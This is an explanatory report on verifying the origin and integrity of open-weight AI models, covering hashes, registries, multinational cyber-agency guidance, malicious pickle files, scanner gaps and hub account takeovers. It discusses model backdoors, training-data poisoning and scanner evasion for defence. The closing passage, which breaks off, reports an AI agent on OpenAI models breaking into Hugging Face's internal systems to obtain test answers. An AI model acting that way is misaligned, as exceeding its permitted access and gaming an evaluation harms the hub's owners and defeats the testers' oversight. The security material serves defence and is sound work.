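# Government guidance on checking the origin and integrity of open-weight AI models

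## Open-weight models and what a company can check about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, change it and, under most licences, publish the changed version. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer and its hosting partners, and customers use the model over the internet.

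Companies use open-weight models to save money and keep control. *Unlocking the Weights*, an August 2026 client alert from the law firm Cooley, points out that a company can run such a model entirely inside its own systems, so its data never goes to an outside provider. The company then has to secure the system itself, and it may lack the indemnities that come with a hosted service. An adopter, meaning a company that runs an open-weight model or a product built on one, also has trouble confirming which model it has. Weights are easy to copy and rename, and several strangers may have handled the file since the developer released it. Governments have begun to help by publishing advice and testing particular models.

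### The files and their route

A downloaded open-weight model is a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space, and developers usually split them into numbered parts. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 1.56 terabytes. The folder also contains some much smaller files: a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a tokenizer that turns text into numbers, often a template that formats conversations for the model, a licence, and a "model card" on which the publisher describes the model. Some folders also include program code that runs when the adopter loads the model.

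The small files matter too, because an altered template can slip an extra instruction into every conversation without changing the weights. For the weights themselves, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), recommends the SafeTensors format instead of Python's "pickle" format, which can run code when loaded.

Suppose a large laboratory trains a model and uploads the files to a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The main hub is Hugging Face, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. A consultancy downloads the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, for example on insurance claims. A hobbyist quantizes the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, and uploads it under a new name. A software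 vendor builds that copy into a claims-handling product, and an insurer buys the product. The insurer, who is the adopter in this example, is four steps from the laboratory and may know only the vendor's name.

Something can go wrong at each step. An attacker can plant bad examples in the training data before the laboratory releases the model. At the hub, someone who has stolen the publisher's password can swap the files, and an impostor can open an account with a nearly identical name. The consultancy can remove safeguards or name the wrong starting model on its page, by mistake or deliberately. The hobbyist's conversion software can have a fault. The vendor can replace the model in a routine update. If the vendor hosts the model and sells access to it, the insurer never holds the files and can rely only on the contract.

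Chains like this are common. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and describes individuals and small groups quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. One such account, Unsloth, was the third-largest source of derivatives on the site by August, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Most of this work helps adopters. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that long chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to tell afterwards who was responsible. They add that nobody can recall a bad release, because existing copies stay in use.

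### Integrity, provenance and behaviour

A company deciding whether to trust a model needs to consider its integrity, provenance and behaviour. Integrity means that the company has exactly the bytes that the publisher released. Provenance covers who the publisher is and what they built the model from. Behaviour determines whether the model is safe for the company's intended use, and the company can learn about it only by testing or studying the model itself.

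Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, is the standard example from ordinary computing. Intruders got into the company's update process and planted malicious code, which the company then shipped to thousands of customers. The file those customers received was genuine and came from the real publisher, but it opened a back door into their networks.

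With models, there are more ways for one answer to be satisfactory while another is not. The insurer's vendor might confirm that its copy matches the hobbyist's upload bit for bit without learning whether the consultancy built its model on Llama, as its page states, or on Qwen. The vendor might know a model's full history, back to a reputable laboratory, and still find that it writes insecure code or contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Or the model might pass every safety test the vendor can think of but descend from one whose licence forbids commercial use.

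### What a hash can settle

Integrity is the easiest of the three to check. The publisher posts a hash, a short value calculated from the file. In practice, the hash changes if any bit of the file changes. The adopter runs the same calculation on the downloaded file and compares the two values. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits.

If a toy model's weights file contains only the character 3, its SHA-256 value begins 4e074085. Suppose an attacker changes the 3 to a 2. This changes one bit in the computer's code for the character, from 00110011 to 00110010, but the new SHA-256 value is completely different and begins d4735e3a. An adopter who compares the values sees the mismatch at once.

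Suppose instead that an honest engineer quantizes the toy model by rounding each number down to the nearest even number. The 3 becomes a 2, so the engineer's file is identical to the attacker's and has the same hash. Real quantization does something similar to billions of numbers, so the publisher's hash will never match a quantized copy, even an honest one. A mismatch proves that the file is different, but not that someone tampered with it. No refinement of the hash could prove tampering, because an honest engineer and an attacker can produce the same file.

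Quantization is one way to make a derivative, which is a model made by altering another model (the base model). The kind of derivative determines what an adopter can still compare with the base model.

| Kind | What its maker does | Does the base publisher's hash still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Uploads the same files under another account | Yes |
| Repackaging | Converts the files to another format | No, even if every weight is the same |
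| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision | No |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, changing its weights | No |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and ships them separately | Yes for the base files; the adapter needs its own hash |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | No |
| Distillation | Trains a different model on the first one's outputs | No; the new model need not contain any of the old weights |

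A matching hash shows only that the adopter's file is the one for which somebody posted the hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who controls the page can replace both. It is safer to get the hash through another channel, or to rely on a digital signature, which ties the hash to the holder of a particular key. An adopter who needs a smaller model can also download the original, check it and quantize it in-house, which takes some skill but avoids relying on a stranger's quantized copy. Keeping a record of the hash is worthwhile in any case, because the company can then check whether it has a particular file if a warning about that file comes out later.

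For derivatives, then, the adopter has to rely on provenance, and the usual evidence is weak. On Hugging Face, the uploader supplies the tag that names the base model. Lambert and Brand (2026) used this tag to count derivatives in *The ATOM Report* and found that spam got through their filters and distorted one month's figures. Counts of models derived from Qwen also differ widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that carries a Qwen tag. Its August report gave 151,448. Alibaba's own figure that month was more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

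### Why ordinary software is easier to check

Companies have run other people's open-source software for decades, and some of the same checks work for open-weight models. Hashes and signatures, for example, work on any file. But a company cannot inspect a model's weights the way it can read source code.

The publisher of an open-source program releases its source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. A user can read the code and compile it into a runnable program. If the project supports repeatable builds, the user can also compare the hash of that program with the hash of the published program. If the two match, the published program was built from that code alone.

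A company cannot check a model's weights by reading them or by rebuilding them. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare weights to a compiled program, except that an expert can take a compiled program apart and work out what it does. Nobody can do that by reading billions of weights, and testing covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight models seldom publish the training data and code needed to rebuild them. Even with both, a second training run would be very expensive and would probably produce somewhat different weights. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, training is often a series of improvised steps that no central file records.

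Software source code is easier for outsiders to check than model weights, though it is easy to overstate the difference. Few companies read the source code they run, and the Log4j flaw that alarmed the software industry sat up to twelve layers down in other programs. But only one competent outsider needs to look at the code, and anyone else can confirm what that person found. Outsiders have much less to examine in a model's weights.

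### How many companies this concerns

Nobody has a full count of open-weight model use, because a company that downloads a model and runs it in-house doesn't have to report it to anyone. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American use of Chinese open-weight models is widespread but often hard to track. Firms that carry or bill for AI traffic can see part of this use, and that part is growing.

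Open-weight models handled 7.3% of enterprise tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the data platform Databricks in July 2026 and 30.9% by November, according to the company's own index (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). On Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models, the share rose from about 11% in April to 29% in June. Roughly one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

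Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives a lower figure for US enterprises. Open models accounted for 19% of their tokens in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending on models, because open models are so cheap. Chinese models took 89% of the spending on open models. These numbers appear in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, so it has a stake in the comparison.

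Companies that pay for platforms serving open models are probably keener on AI than most. Only 6.1% of businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp paid for such a platform in July (Fortune, 2026). Developers have gone further in using open models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who add AI to their applications, found that about half of those using open models had one in production.

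Hugging Face reports that Chinese developers' models made up 41% of downloads on its site in the year to March 2026, a larger share than any other country's. Lambert and Brand, who follow about 1,500 prominent language models, count 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones from November 2023 to March 2026. Neither figure measures use, because both count any request for the file as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one.

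By February 2026, 70% of new derivatives had a Chinese base model, according to Lambert and Brand. For an adopter, an American name on the upload page is therefore weak evidence that the base model is American.

### Why companies check too little

Any company can hash a file, but finding out how a model behaves takes experts, computing time and patience. Companies that consider only their own interest will do too little of this testing. Suppose a thorough test of a popular model costs $300,000, and knowing the result would save each of 500 adopters an expected $5,000 in losses. The test would save them $2.5 million in total, but no adopter will pay for it, because each would save far less than the test costs and does best to wait for another to pay.

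Some of the harm also falls on outsiders. If the insurer's model leaks claimants' medical details, the insurer will consider the claimants' loss only as far as a court or regulator forces it to. Vendors also have little incentive to check their models thoroughly, because buyers who can't tell a well-checked model from an unchecked one won't pay extra for the checking.

The same problem arises with integrity, although the work involved is trivial by comparison. Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing the signing keys is tedious. Developers have to do this work for the benefit of the people who download their models.

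None of this shows that a government would do the job well. Hubs already scan uploads, security firms sell tests, and large vendors have reputations to lose. But a firm that sells test results has to keep them from people who haven't paid, while a government can publish them, which would help most. A government can also recommend that companies record the hashes of their model files, or require publishers and vendors to disclose what they built on.

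The 200 most popular models on Hugging Face, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of downloads, so a government agency could cover about half of all downloads by testing 200 models. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each. No agency will test those, so the companies that use them will need tools they can run themselves.

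## The joint guidance of eight countries' cyber agencies, March 2026

Written advice costs a government little, and it can reach the users of models that no agency will ever test. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, issued the first version of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) alone on 16 October 2025. It covers the AI supply chain, meaning the data, models, software, hardware and outside services behind an AI system. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States worked with the Directorate on the revised version, dated 5 March 2026, and all of them put their names to it. The American partner was the National Security Agency (NSA).

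New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also publishes the joint text, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance is voluntary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* recommends using it to draw up questions and requirements for vendors, and includes some questions, such as "How do you ensure a model is not hiding malware?" A company that downloads a model from an unknown publisher has no vendor to ask, so it has to find the answers itself.

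### What changed between October and March

The Australian Signals Directorate's short change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the main additions, which are new sections on assessing the whole supply chain, revising a company's risk management, quarantining and testing outside data before use, and testing how models perform. The last is only partly new. The October text already had a paragraph on testing and monitoring, which the partners split in two and expanded.

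Two changes matter more to adopters of open-weight models but are easy to miss. The agencies now tell companies to keep a registry of approved model versions, an addition missing from the change log. They also tell companies to "require and maintain" an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of what went into a model. In October the Australians had only noted that such lists were emerging.

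The partners set stricter expectations for records than the October text did, but they also removed or weakened some of its claims. The October text cited surveys in which around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and around 25% had been victims of data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in training data. In March the partners replaced these figures with "the majority" and "several". They also deleted a sentence that called scanners for hidden malware effective against some methods, so companies now have to judge such tools for themselves.

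### What a company would do

If the insurer from the earlier example dropped its vendor and ran an open-weight model on its own machines, its engineers would start by choosing a weight-only file format, such as SafeTensors, and setting their software to load nothing else. The agencies give this advice with fewer reservations than almost any other, writing that these formats rarely have significant downsides.

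The insurer would next choose a source. The agencies recommend "trusted and reputable providers", and in March they added that a company should look for publishers who disclose their training data sources, safety evaluations and bias tests. The insurer would read the model cards and favour a laboratory that reports these things. It would then download the file and compare its hash with the publisher's, or check the publisher's digital signature if there is one.

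The file then goes into the registry, a list of the exact versions that staff have verified, tested and approved. Recording each file's hash there lets staff detect when a publisher has put new weights under an old name. The registry is most useful if the insurer's servers load only files whose hashes are on the list, a step the agencies don't spell out.

Before approving the model, the insurer would test it on, say, 500 old claims with known correct outcomes. The model might get 465 right, or 93%. The insurer would repeat the test at intervals and after every update, and would have good reason to hold back a new version that got only 430 right, or 86%. NCSC-NZ and its partners also sensibly warn that the company must protect the test set, because anyone who can alter the reference answers can make a bad model look good.

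Such a test measures ordinary performance and is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. If a trigger phrase occurs in one claim in 100,000, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the 500 test claims contains it, and an attacker can choose a far rarer phrase.

After approval, the insurer would monitor the model by logging its inputs and outputs and having someone look into odd answers or leaks of personal details. The registry makes these logs more informative. If the answers get worse while the hash stays the same, the weights haven't changed, so the cause must be something else, perhaps the conversation template, the software that runs the model or a new kind of claim.

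AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) and contracts matter most to an insurer that keeps its vendor and never holds the model files. It would ask for an AIBOM before signing and a new one whenever the model changes. The agencies also suggest contract terms on audit rights, continuity of service, separate cloud hosting, the vendor's use of customer data for training, and how the two sides divide responsibility for security. Their examples don't include a duty to give notice before replacing the model. The insurer should add one, since its earlier checks wouldn't cover a model swapped in without notice.

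### Changes made before publication

The agencies concede that hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source. They make this point about datasets and refer readers back to it when discussing models. If someone altered the model before the publisher calculated the hash, the adopter's copy will still match that hash.

Altering training data can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, two other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes an attack on large image datasets stored as lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have let the registration lapse. An attacker who buys those domains can replace the pictures, and a developer who later downloads the dataset will train on the replacements. The agencies put the usual cost of buying enough domains for the attack at roughly $1,000, and in one case at $60.

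The agencies recommend that whoever compiles the dataset attach a hash to each item, so that developers can discard any item that has changed. This works, but only the developer can do the check, and an adopter who receives the finished weights cannot tell whether the developer did it.

### Rebuilding a model from its parts

The joint guidance recommends "reproducible builds", a method that lets users check a published program against its source code. For a model, this would mean repeating the training, which is one way to find out what happened before publication. This is nearly impossible for large models at present, because developers seldom release the training data and a second training run is so expensive.

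Even a company with the data and money to repeat the training would probably get slightly different weights, and one different digit in one weight is enough to change the hash. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the total. In standard arithmetic on most computers, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training involves an enormous number of such sums spread over many chips, and their order can vary from one run to the next. The differences feed into later steps and grow. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but to get the same weights they also need the same hardware and software as the original team.

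Reproducible builds make much more sense for the later steps in a model's history. Quantizing a model or converting it to another format is a fixed calculation that takes minutes or hours, and the same software and settings will normally produce the same file each time. If the hobbyist in the earlier example published the hash of the starting file, the software version and the settings, anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. One competent outsider could do this for everyone who uses the copy. A government could recommend that people who upload quantized models publish these details, which would take little effort. Matching hashes would show that the hobbyist added nothing, but they would not check the consultancy's fine-tuning or the laboratory's original training.

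### Pruning and the broken hash

The agencies also recommend altering a model before use to destroy anything hidden inside it. They list pruning (removing some of the weights), compression and fine-tuning as effective techniques, but warn that they often reduce the model's performance.

In a simplified example, an attacker hides part of a malicious program in the final digits (4, 7 and 2) of three model weights, 0.5184, 0.2307 and 0.9462. Changing these digits hardly affects the model's answers, so the model still performs normally. If the adopter rounds the weights to 0.52, 0.23 and 0.95, the hidden code is lost. Pruning the second weight would remove the 7 and leave a gap in the code.

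The joint text contains no test results for these techniques, and an attacker who expects pruning can store several copies of the message. The hidden digits also do nothing until another program reads them and runs the result. An adopter who loads only files that contain nothing but weights, and runs none of the code that comes with the model, removes the most convenient place to put that program. This takes less work than pruning and doesn't make the model worse, so it should come first.

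Pruning also conflicts with the advice on hashes. Like quantization, it changes the file, so the company can no longer use the publisher's hash to verify the file in use. The agencies don't discuss this conflict, but their advice on registries resolves it if the company first checks the original against the publisher's hash and records it, then prunes it, tests the result, and records the pruned file as a new version with its own hash.

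For example, the weights file of the toy model from the first section contained only the character 3. If the engineer rounds the 3 down to a 2, the registry then holds two entries.

| Hash begins | Where the file came from | What staff checked | Approved for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e074085 | The publisher's official page | Hash matches the publisher's | No, kept for comparison |
| d4735e3a | Made in-house from 4e074085 by rounding down to an even number | Passed the performance tests | Yes |

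An auditor can find the cause of the change in the registry, which records what the company did and to which file. The hash alone doesn't show this. The auditor can also repeat the rounding, which should produce the second hash again. Fine-tuning is unlikely to be exactly repeatable, so the auditor would have to rely on the company's records and new tests.

The record also has to be hard to falsify, and on this point the data guidance from the NSA and its partners is more useful than the joint text. They recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that the history be kept in a signed, append-only ledger. The same arrangement would suit altered weights. It would not protect a company that pruned a poisoned model and approved it in good faith, because neither the registry nor the signatures show what the model learned in training.

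### Which source, which derivative, what first

The joint guidance does not explain how an adopter can recognise a trusted provider. A big laboratory presumably qualifies, but many models on Hugging Face come from individuals and small groups, some of them competent and well known. The ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a French guide co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, has a checklist that includes suppliers' reputation and financial health, which is reasonable for assessing a vendor but little help with a hobbyist.

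The University of Oxford has to apply such guidance itself, and its *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is more concrete. It tells staff to look for a verified account, compare it with the publisher's own website and review its past activity. They should download only from the original source, avoid mirrored or re-uploaded copies unless someone has validated them separately, and never treat a high download count as evidence of safety. A government could make the first of these steps easier by publishing a list of the official accounts and file hashes of the most popular models. The list would confirm only identity, and the government would have to state this prominently because companies would be tempted to read it as an endorsement.

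The joint text has no separate advice on derivatives, although following its recommendations on fine-tuning and compression produces them. Oxford's staff have to find out which base model a derivative comes from and check that model's history too. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) goes further by defining a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model. Under that definition, the consultancy and the hobbyist are both developers, and both "shall" release hashes for the components they pass on. A company that deploys a model must run its own evaluations of it, tell users before updating it, and justify in writing any choice of a poorly documented model.

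The code is voluntary, so its "shall" requirements bind only those who choose to follow it, and hobbyists may not know about it. The government also admits that some developer duties fit open-source models less well. Organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be covered, so model hubs would probably fall outside the code, even though nearly everyone in the supply chain depends on them.

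The third gap is the lack of a set order of work. NCSC-NZ and its partners leave each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. Singapore does much the same. According to the OECD, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are voluntary and use a four-step process in which a company identifies its risks, ranks them by impact and available resources, applies controls and assesses the remaining risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie says Singapore's supply chain advice includes verifying the integrity of models and using trusted providers.

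Large banks have staff who can carry out a risk assessment like this, but a firm with two IT people needs a short list of steps, which can be ordered by the time they take. Choosing a weight-only format, downloading from the original publisher and recording the hash take an afternoon at most. Testing the model on the company's own work takes days and is worth doing for anything that affects customers. The joint guidance also recommends pruning and training several models to compare their answers, which is needed only for high-risk uses. The French guide specifies that the integrity check should come before anyone loads the file.

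Oxford's checklist does put its steps in order, with some to take before download, some before testing and some before deployment. It ends with three questions, the first of which is whether staff can trace where the model came from and what it was trained on. If they can't, they must not proceed. Read literally, this would rule out most open-weight models, including those of the best-known laboratories, because their developers don't publish the training data. The university presumably accepts a general description of the data, but staff then have to trust the developer that it is accurate.

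The NSA and its partners advise companies to consider requiring a formal certificate from model providers that the system is free from known compromised data. A large customer might get one from a vendor, but someone who downloads a free model has no contract with the laboratory and is unlikely to get one. Even a certificate would cover only the compromised data that the provider knew about. The agencies acknowledge that filtering training data at this scale can only be done on a best-effort basis, and that they can't yet prescribe methods for it.

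### From advice to a standard

ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the UK code first into a technical specification and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which a customer can cite in a contract. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes a consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. The standard keeps the code's thirteen principles, and a guide provides worked cases, including a law firm that combines an open-access language model with confidential casework.

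ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date of adoption and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to adopt the standard and withdraw conflicting ones. A companion document sets out how to assess whether a system conforms. Governments could therefore make conformity a requirement for their suppliers without writing new technical rules. But the standard still includes the caveat about open-source models, so a vendor's certificate would be better evidence of the vendor's procedures than of the history of the weights it downloaded.

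### How many companies follow the advice

There is much more advice than evidence on whether companies follow it. The official texts don't include figures for how many companies check hashes, keep a registry or ask for an AIBOM.

In the UK government's 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed its plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But people who respond to a consultation on AI security are probably more interested in the subject than most, and agreeing with a principle is easier than carrying it out. Oxford's checklist shows that a large institution can turn this kind of advice into a procedure, though it doesn't prove that staff follow it. Developers are reluctant to sign their uploads even with the tools available, which is a reason to expect low uptake where the work is tedious and mostly benefits others.

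Britain already surveys businesses every year about their cyber security, so it could fairly cheaply ask those that run open-weight models whether they keep a list of approved versions and whether anyone checked the hash of the last model they downloaded. If hardly any did, another guide would be unlikely to help much, and it would be better to get hubs and loading software to make these checks automatically.

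## Malicious files on public model hubs

Model hubs such as Hugging Face automatically scan uploaded files and show the results on the model's page. The scans look mainly for hidden code, because some model file formats can run code on the machine that opens them. A matching hash doesn't protect against malicious code that the uploader included in the file.

### Files that can run code

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into those that hold only data and those that also hold instructions. The best-known format with instructions is pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving an object. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out each step as it reads it. For the toy model whose only weight is 3, the steps might be to create an empty list, put 3 in it and stop. Other steps can fetch a function installed on the machine and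 run it. An attacker can add steps that send the user's passwords to a server abroad, and Python will run them and then finish building the model, which works normally, so the user sees nothing unusual.

Pickle files can include steps that call functions because some models contain custom parts that are easiest to rebuild that way. A SafeTensors file has no such steps. It contains only a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. GGUF, a common format for quantized models, also holds only data.

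Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold one model) that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

A company that has to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. One such loader, PickleBall, blocked all 84 malicious files in its developers' test collection, but it also blocked 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Thirty-six of those 51 were YOLO models, which companies use to find objects in images.

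### What a safe format leaves exposed

Even when a model's weights are in a safe format, the configuration file and any custom code in its folder can still be dangerous. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, has a setting that refuses custom code, and careful users keep it on.

For about six months that setting didn't fully work. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, that let an attacker run code by adding one entry to a model's configuration file. The entry pointed to a second repository, and Transformers downloaded and ran code from it without a warning. SafeTensors offered no protection because the attack didn't involve the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) notes that even organisations following Hugging Face's own security advice were exposed.

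Pluto Security says the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the user had also installed a particular add-on package. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), the record kept by Spain's national cyber security institute, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Updating fixes the problem in either case. Hugging Face released the corrected version on 4 March 2026 and INCIBE published its record on 24 May, so a company that updates its software every month was probably protected before the record appeared.

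A related flaw affected one type of model in version 5.2.0 of the library. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the library read the custom-code setting from the downloaded configuration file, so the uploader's choice overrode the user's.

Even converting a model to a safer format can be risky. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) records a flaw in a Transformers conversion function that could let a malicious model run code on the machine of anyone who converted it. A company that converts pickle files to SafeTensors should therefore do so on an isolated machine.

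### Flagged files and harmful files

The largest published scan is by the security company Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner checks public files on Hugging Face. The company's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

Guardian flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, so the 51,700 models it flagged may include harmless ones. Protect AI defends this policy by saying that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The policy is sensible for a cautious buyer, but the total doesn't measure how common attacks are, and the company didn't say how many of the models would have harmed a user.

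Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested models from three public hubs by running them and recording what they did to the machine. Of the 145,000 models they tested, all uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 there.

Only two of the 41 are described as "real-world malware". One gave a remote attacker control of the computer that loaded it. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads, some of them probably automated, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. The model described on its page needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, so its size was reason for suspicion. The other was disguised as a small set of fine-tuned weights. It collected details about the machine and sent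 them out.

Ali and Case also ran four ordinary scanners, which inspect a file without loading it, on 10,000 of the models. At least one scanner flagged 565 of these, and manual inspection found that 8 of the flagged models (1.4%) were malicious.

Hugging Face's most serious label, "unsafe", was no more reliable on popular models. In the repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, the site had marked 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used a common Python function for an ordinary purpose, and the scanner flagged the function because attackers also use it.

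### How scanners miss things

The scanners raise false alarms and also miss some malicious files. Ali and Case tested the four scanners and their own tool, ModelShield, on PickleBall's collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and then on the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Hugging Face models caught, of 41 |
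|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan matters most here because Hugging Face uses it. It detected 94% of the models in the older collection but only 56% of those found in 2026.

The last column overstates ModelShield's performance, since the 41 models are the ones ModelShield itself found. It detected 5 of the 8 malicious models that the other scanners found among the 10,000. Its 37 misses in the older collection are less serious than they look, because 16 of those files only printed a message and 4 targeted Windows, while the test machines ran Linux. The error rates change considerably depending on whether files that only print a message are defined as malicious.

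Ordinary scanners mostly work from lists of dangerous functions, so an attacker can use a function that isn't on the list or pack the file in a way the scanner can't open. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two such models on Hugging Face in early 2025, both of which would have given a remote attacker access to the user's machine. Their makers had used an unusual compression format, which is probably why the scanner PickleScan didn't flag them. The files were also damaged partway through. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, and gave only an error if it wasn't. Python doesn't check first, so it would run the harmful code at the start of the file before reaching the damage.

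ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a trial of the method than a campaign against real users. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. An attacker can still run the same public scanners before uploading and adjust a file until it passes.

Hugging Face has also added outside scanners. Protect AI's Guardian has checked its public files since October 2024, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results now appear on the site. Using more scanners catches more threats but also produces more conflicting results. Protect AI reports that Guardian was flagging models affected by a serious flaw in Keras, another AI library, before the flaw became public. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face can mark a model dangerous when JFrog's own scanner doesn't, and vice versa.

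A "Safe" label can be worse than no label if it is wrong. The 2025 study *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* tested Hugging Face's labels by uploading files to the hub. Hugging Face showed "Safe" for two malicious files in the Skops format, which none of its scanners could read, and "Unsafe" for harmless Keras models that contained a certain kind of custom layer. Hugging Face acknowledges in its documentation, as quoted by Protect AI, that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof", and it leaves the final check to the user.

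Newer scanners may do much better. DITTO, a tool built by Qin and colleagues, traces what a pickle file would do without running its dangerous steps, then has a language model judge whether those steps make sense for rebuilding a model. On their own benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Attackers haven't yet had time to work around it. Because malicious models are rare, even a 0.7% error rate would mean about 70 false alarms in 10,000 models, against perhaps 8 correct ones. Scanners for hidden code also can't find harmful behaviour that a model learned in training.

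### Trusted names with new owners

An attacker may not need to fool a scanner if users already trust a model's name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model name, and many programs download whatever is currently at that address. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address.

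If a publisher moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, and programs keep working. But if the publisher then deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, programs that use the old address will get the stranger's files instead, and users may not notice.

Unit 42 found that the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. In each case, its researchers registered an abandoned account name, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained access to the environment where the cloud service ran it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to account names that could be taken over in the same way. The tests showed that the method worked, but not that criminals had used it.

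The cloud catalogues presumably looked trustworthy to customers, some of whom may never have visited Hugging Face. Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now checks daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment.

Pinning is a better defence because it doesn't depend on the name. A program that pins a model requests an exact version by a long identifier, which the hub's version-control system calculates from the contents. An impostor's repository won't contain a matching version, so the download will fail. Pinning doesn't help if the version the company first chose contains a malicious file, because the program will keep requesting that version.

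### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A pinned version or a recorded hash is also useful if someone breaks into the hub itself. In July 2026 an AI agent got into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) later said the agent was running on OpenAI models, which the company had been testing for hacking ability, and that the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

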